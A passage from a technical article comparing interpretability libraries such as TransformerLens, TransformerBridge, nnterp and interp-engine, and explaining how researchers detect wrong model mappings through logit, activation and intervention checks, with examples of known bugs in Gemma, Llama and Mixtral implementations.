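| Forward pass | Hugging Face's, but the bridge recomputes attention for many models | Hugging Face's | vLLM's by default |
| Reach of the standard names | Usually down to single heads, attention scores and feed-forward neurons | Blocks, attention layers and feed-forward layers, plus attention patterns for most tested models | 34 points, including separate residual streams |
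| Speed | Similar to Hugging Face's code with eager attention | Similar to Hugging Face's code, but slower with access to attention patterns | About 7 times as fast as Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Jacobian Lens, according to Lin |
| Cost of a new architecture | An adapter with settings, a component mapping and weight conversions | A list of names, plus a function for attention patterns | Support in vLLM, plus hook points in vLLM's code for the model |

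Dumas cites a test in which NNsight was at least as fast as TransformerLens and used less memory. That test dates from 2024, before TransformerBridge, so it applies only to HookedTransformer.

nnterp might eventually run on a serving engine too. Its to-do list includes vLLM support once NNsight has it, and NNsight now comes with a wrapper for vLLM. A rename table alone wouldn't be enough, however. For models like Llama, `layers_output` would also have to add the two tensors that a vLLM block returns.

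## How a wrong mapping is found

A language model with a slightly wrong mapping usually still writes fluent text. Suppose the correct next token leads the runner-up by 3 logits, which makes it about 20 times as likely. If a fault cuts the lead to 2 logits, the correct token is still about 7 times as likely, so a program that always picks the most likely token produces the same text.

Some faults are obvious. mistovek016 reports in *Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'* that Qwen1.5 answered "Hello!" by repeating a few Chinese characters when TransformerLens ran it on a Mac's graphics processor. The same code worked on a cloud GPU. Other faults only show up in a comparison. In *Llama 2 7B output differs from Hugging Face*, galopyz compared a teaching reimplementation of Llama 2 with Hugging Face's version, always taking the most likely token, and got different texts. GPT-2 had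 matched in the same kind of test, so a match on one architecture is weak evidence that the next will match. One possible cause is the pairing of rotary coordinates, since galopy (2025) points out in *RoPE* that Llama's original code and Hugging Face's implement RoPE differently.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The library leaves out a softcap | Wrong, but sometimes only for certain prompts |
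| Wrong weight layout | A converter splits Pythia's joint matrix in GPT-2's order | Usually badly wrong |
| Numerical drift | Two programs add the same numbers in a different order | Slightly different |
| Wrong hook | `hook_resid_mid` returns the attention output | None |

Numerical drift occurs because a computer rounds after every step, so two correct programs can get different results by adding the same numbers in a different order. In bfloat16, the numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258. TransformerLens 2.10.0 reduced this kind of drift by replacing a general-purpose multiplication routine called einsum in many places, including the attention code. The project describes the result as a large improvement in accuracy.

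### Checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Missing parts, a wrong number of heads | Transposed square matrices, wrong order, wrong formulas |
| Loss on ordinary text | Errors that clearly damage predictions | Small errors, and errors on rare tokens |
| Logits against Hugging Face | Any computational error that affects the test prompts | Wrong hooks, and faults in Hugging Face's code |
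| Activations after each layer | The place where an error begins | Quantities that Hugging Face doesn't return |
| Interventions with a known effect | Hooks that hold the wrong quantity or do nothing | Any hook the researcher doesn't test |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. If a fault lowers p from 0.50 to 0.48, the loss on that token rises from 0.69 to 0.73. The losses on two ordinary paragraphs can easily differ by more than that, so a researcher needs the correct loss on the same text for comparison. But a very high loss is suspicious even without a reference, which makes this check useful when Hugging Face's code may be wrong.

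The bugs that a logit comparison can reveal depend on the length of the prompt. TransformerLens recommends starting with one token, then 5 to 10, then more, because most adapter bugs appear with one. But a one-token prompt can't reveal a wrong rotary pairing, and a missing sliding window affects the logits only when the prompt is longer than the window.

Generation and batching need their own tests. BLOOM models in TransformerLens produced strange output when they reused stored keys and values, until version 2.9.0 fixed the bug. A test that runs each prompt once from the beginning would have missed it, because such a test never reuses stored keys and values. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave different results when the same prompts were run in a batch and one at a time. A proposed fix for left padding, the dummy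 tokens added to the start of shorter prompts to match the longest, solved the problem in one setup but not in another.

A similar symptom can be harmless. In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change*, a user batched identical copies of one prompt, so no padding was needed. Llama 3 8B's logits still changed with the number of copies, but the differences disappeared in 32-bit precision, so they came from rounding.

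**Activations after each layer.** Once the logits disagree, the next step is to find where the disagreement starts. Hugging Face returns the residual stream after each block on request:

```python
hf_out = hf_model(ids, output_hidden_states=True)
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(ids)
for i in range(bridge.cfg.n_layers - 1):
    diff = hf_out.hidden_states[i + 1] - cache[f"blocks.{i}.hook_out"]
    print(i, diff.abs().max())
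```

The two models have to be separate copies because TransformerBridge replaces modules inside the model it wraps. The loop skips the last block because Hugging Face's code for models like GPT-2 and Llama applies the final normalization before it returns the last entry. Comparing that entry with the block's output would show a mismatch even if the mapping were correct.

The pattern of differences often points to the cause. If the embeddings already disagree, the adapter may lack Gemma's embedding factor. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, TransformerLens suggests checking the number of key-value heads. If the queries, keys and values match but the logits are wrong everywhere, the rotary base is a likely cause. It's best to make these comparisons with the published weights and switch on weight processing only after the results match. If an error appears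 then, the researcher can turn the processing steps off one at a time. TransformerLens' tests load GPT-2 with and without processing for the same reason, according to the project's *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*.

**Interventions with a known effect.** Logit tests of a wrapped model miss an adapter that has swapped `gate_proj` and `up_proj`, but a researcher can detect the swap by doubling the output of `mlp.in`. This output should be the linear term, so doubling it should double the product of the gate and linear branches. With a SiLU activation, a gate of 2 and a linear term of 1.5 give a product of 2.64, which should rise to 5.28. If it rises to 5.89 instead, `mlp.in` is really the gate.

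Similar tests work for other architectures. When `hook_z` is zero for every head, the attention output must equal the output bias at every position. In a model with sequential blocks, x_pre plus `hook_attn_out` must equal x_mid. This second check would fail if the attention hook came before Gemma 2's output normalization, and it needs only the cached activations from one run.

### Separating rounding from a real fault

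According to TransformerLens, one recurring adapter bug is reading ε, the small constant in RMSNorm, from the wrong attribute. Llama's normalization calls it `variance_epsilon`, while most others call it `eps`. Suppose the model uses 10⁻⁶, the library uses 10⁻⁵, and the vector entering the final normalization has a mean square of 0.01. A logit that should be 20 becomes

$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 10^{-6}}{0.01 + 10^{-5}}} \approx 19.991$$

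The difference is 0.009. If the mean square is 1 instead, the same fault changes the logit by only 0.00009. The table compares both cases with a harmless difference in the order of additions:

| Cause | bfloat16 | float32 | float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ε, mean square 0.01 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Wrong ε, mean square 1 | 0 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Rounding only | 0 or 0.125 | 0.00004 | about 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

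In bfloat16, numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart. Both faulty logits therefore round to 20, which hides the fault, while harmless rounding can shift a logit by 0.125. TransformerLens treats differences below 0.01 as normal in bfloat16, but that limit can't apply to individual logits of this size, because any nonzero difference between them is at least 0.125.

By TransformerLens's standards, differences in float32 should be below 0.00005, and anything from 0.0001 upward is suspicious. The difference of 0.009 clearly indicates a fault, but 0.00009 falls between the two limits. Running both models in float64 shows whether it comes from rounding or a wrong ε, because rounding errors shrink by about eight orders of magnitude while the effect of a wrong ε stays the same. The test doesn't alter the published weights, because float32 and float64 can represent every bfloat16 number exactly.

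Running both models in float64 doesn't always remove rounding differences. Hugging Face's Llama code converts vectors to float32 inside the normalization, even in a float64 model, while HookedTransformer keeps them in float64. A difference that shrinks only partway therefore needs further checking before anyone calls it a bug.

Even two copies of the same Hugging Face model can produce different outputs in bfloat16. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, loaded one copy directly in that format and converted the other after loading. The intermediate and final outputs differed, and Bakshi didn't know why. The later conversion also rounds the table of rotary frequencies, which is one plausible cause. With a base of 10,000 and heads of width 128, the second frequency would change from 0.8660 to 0.8672, which would add 1.2 radians to the rotation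 over 1,000 tokens.

### Mismatches in published versions

TransformerLens has fixed errors in its support for most major model families. The Llama 2 and Pythia entries come from release notes reproduced in *Transformer-lens*, a page by Safety, a company that tracks Python packages. The rest come from TransformerLens' own release notes.

| Model | Problem | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Logit errors of around 1, reduced to around 0.0001 | 1.11.0 |
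| Pythia | Failed automated accuracy tests | 1.11.0 |
| Gemma 2 | Attention scale | 2.3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Rotary base and frequency scaling | 2.8.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incompatibility | 2.15.0 |

The notes for Llama 2 and Pythia don't give the cause. An error of 1 in Llama 2's logits can multiply the odds between two tokens by e (about 2.7), enough to affect most measurements of what a head contributes. Version 2.8.1 also added a tool for comparing logits between models.

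Some errors appear only when a model is run in a particular way. Safety lists a fix for attention layers that left out their output bias when the weights were compressed to 4 bits. Testing the same model in full precision would not have revealed this error.

A reported error in the mapping of Gemma 2 was even easier to miss. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists a report, labeled "implementation-inaccuracy", that the library had the local and global attention layers in the wrong order. The local layers have a window of 4,096 tokens, so a researcher could compare thousands of ordinary sentences with Hugging Face's results and find a perfect match.

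Mixtral's outputs can differ from those of the Hugging Face version even when the mapping is correct, because rounding alone can change which experts the router chooses. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in half precision, the absolute error of Mixtral's logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It recommends skipping weight processing or using higher precision. If a few large errors appear among many small ones, the first thing to check is whether the two models chose the same experts for the tokens with large errors.

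### A tuple that became a tensor

When Llama's and Qwen's blocks switched from tuples to bare tensors in Transformers 4.54, the models' predictions stayed the same, but experiments could go wrong. A script that adds a steering vector to the residual stream might contain this line:

```python
output[0][:] += steering_vector
```

The line steers every prompt in the batch if the output is a tuple, but only the first if it is a tensor. In a batch of 32 similar prompts, an average effect of 0.64 logits would fall to 0.02, and the researcher might conclude that the vector does nothing. The line works correctly in both versions with a single prompt, so a quick test wouldn't reveal the problem.

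nnterp caught the change on the first day, Dumas reports, because it tests every model as it loads. It checks four properties:

1. The modules return tensors of the expected shape.
2. Attention weights sum to one.
3. Interventions change the model's output.
4. Skipping layers preserves causality.

The shape check suits this bug because one prompt's residual stream has two dimensions instead of three. The other checks mainly detect a hook that is disconnected or attached to the wrong kind of object. If a rename table swapped the attention and feed-forward layers, their outputs would still have the right shape, and changing either would still affect the predictions. Checking that an attention pattern sums to one would also pass a wrong pattern that comes from a softmax, and would fail a correct one from gpt-oss because part of the weight goes to the sink.

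Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs. They are still valuable because they run on the researcher's own computer, with the version of Transformers installed there. Researchers can also run the full set on a custom model with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

### What "verified" means for TransformerBridge

TransformerBridge has a more detailed test program, `verify_models`, which compares a wrapped model with the original and records the results. TransformerLens' *Contributing* gives these requirements:

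| Phase | What it tests | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output against Hugging Face | 100% |
| 2 | Hook points and gradients | 75%, and the logit and loss tests must pass |
| 3 | Weight processing | 75%, and the logit and loss tests must pass |
| 4 | Quality of generated text | None, but a score below 50% adds a warning |
| 7 and 8 | Image and audio input | 75%, and the forward pass must work |

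A model can therefore count as verified even if some of its hook tests failed, so the phase 2 score is more informative to an interpretability researcher than the overall status. The text score also matters because, according to TransformerLens, a score below 100% on a small model can indicate a real adapter bug that the other phases missed, such as a wrong setting for the beginning-of-text token.

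The results go into a public table that lists each model's status, text quality, verification date and any notes. The text quality scores apply only to English. Most supported models have no verification result yet, so the table is most useful for checking the exact model a researcher plans to study. A good result for a smaller model from the same family is weaker evidence, because tokenizer settings can differ within a family.

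New adapters also need two sets of automated tests. One builds the adapter from an artificial configuration and checks its structure without loading weights. The other loads a real model and compares its logits with Hugging Face's, using float32 and eager attention. If no small model is available for the second test, the author only has to note that it is missing.

HookedTransformer, the older class, is tested less thoroughly. TransformerLens has switched off its end-to-end tests because tests interfered with each other, and warns that changes to the class are essentially untested at that level. Researchers who keep using HookedTransformer should repeat their own logit comparison after every update.

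### Comparing independent engines

Neuronpedia tested interp-engine on more than 50 models, comparing its outputs with those of Hugging Face and other interpretability engines. Lin reports that this uncovered several wrong outputs in the other engines, which Neuronpedia helped fix. The announcement doesn't name the engines or say how large a difference counted as an error, but the comparison scripts are public.

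Since interp-engine runs on vLLM by default, the comparison is between two separately written versions of each model. If both give the same answer, a coding mistake in either is unlikely. But they round differently, so the tolerance has to be looser than for TransformerBridge. In the forum thread *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user measured relative errors of up to 1% in float32. For a log-probability of −2, that would be an error of 0.02, which is 200 times the difference that counts as suspicious in TransformerLens.

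### When Hugging Face is wrong

Independent programs can still share the same wrong number. The published configuration for Gemma 2 9B specified dividing attention scores by √224, where 224 is the width of the residual stream divided by the number of heads. In *9B*, danielhanchen pointed out that Google's own code uses 256, and Google's configuration on Hugging Face was corrected. The wrong value made every score about 7% too large before the softcap. llama.cpp had the same error until *llama : fix Gemma-2 Query scaling factors* corrected it. Before these fixes, comparing llama.cpp with a program that used the published configuration would not have revealed the error, because both used the wrong value.

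The first Gemma models had similar problems. Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, investigated them after noticing discrepancies in the loss, and compared several implementations with Google's original:

- Hugging Face used the exact GELU function, while Google used an approximation. For an input of 2, these give 1.9545 and 1.9546.
- Hugging Face calculated rotary embeddings in bfloat16 instead of float32, which Transformers 4.38.2 fixed.
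- Keras, another machine learning library, stored token positions in bfloat16. Positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, so the two tokens got the same rotation.

More precise arithmetic can make a library match the original model less closely. For a width of 3,072, Google's code rounds Gemma's embedding factor, √d_model, from 55.4256 to 55.5 in bfloat16, so a library that used the exact square root would be slightly wrong.

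A wrapper inherits all such faults from Hugging Face, and a reimplementation that passes a strict logit test has to copy them. The best protection is to compare against the developer's own code, if it is public. Otherwise, an unexpectedly high loss is one of the few warning signs.

### The same name for a different quantity

Hook names can also change meaning between versions of a library. In HookedTransformer's layer normalization, `hook_normalized` came after the learned scale γ and shift β in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/ 93%* (2024). It comes before them in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py* (2026), which matches its position in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/rms_norm.py* (2026), but a comment in the layer normalization code still describes the hook as being on the output.

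For x = (5, 1), γ = (2, 3) and β = (1, 0), the old hook holds (3, −3) and the new one holds (1, −1). In float32, the layer's output is (3, −3) in both versions, so comparing logits does not reveal the change. Default weight processing also hides the change, because it removes γ and β.

Setting the hook to zero in an unprocessed model does reveal it. The next layer then receives (0, 0) in the old version and β, which is (1, 0), in the new version.
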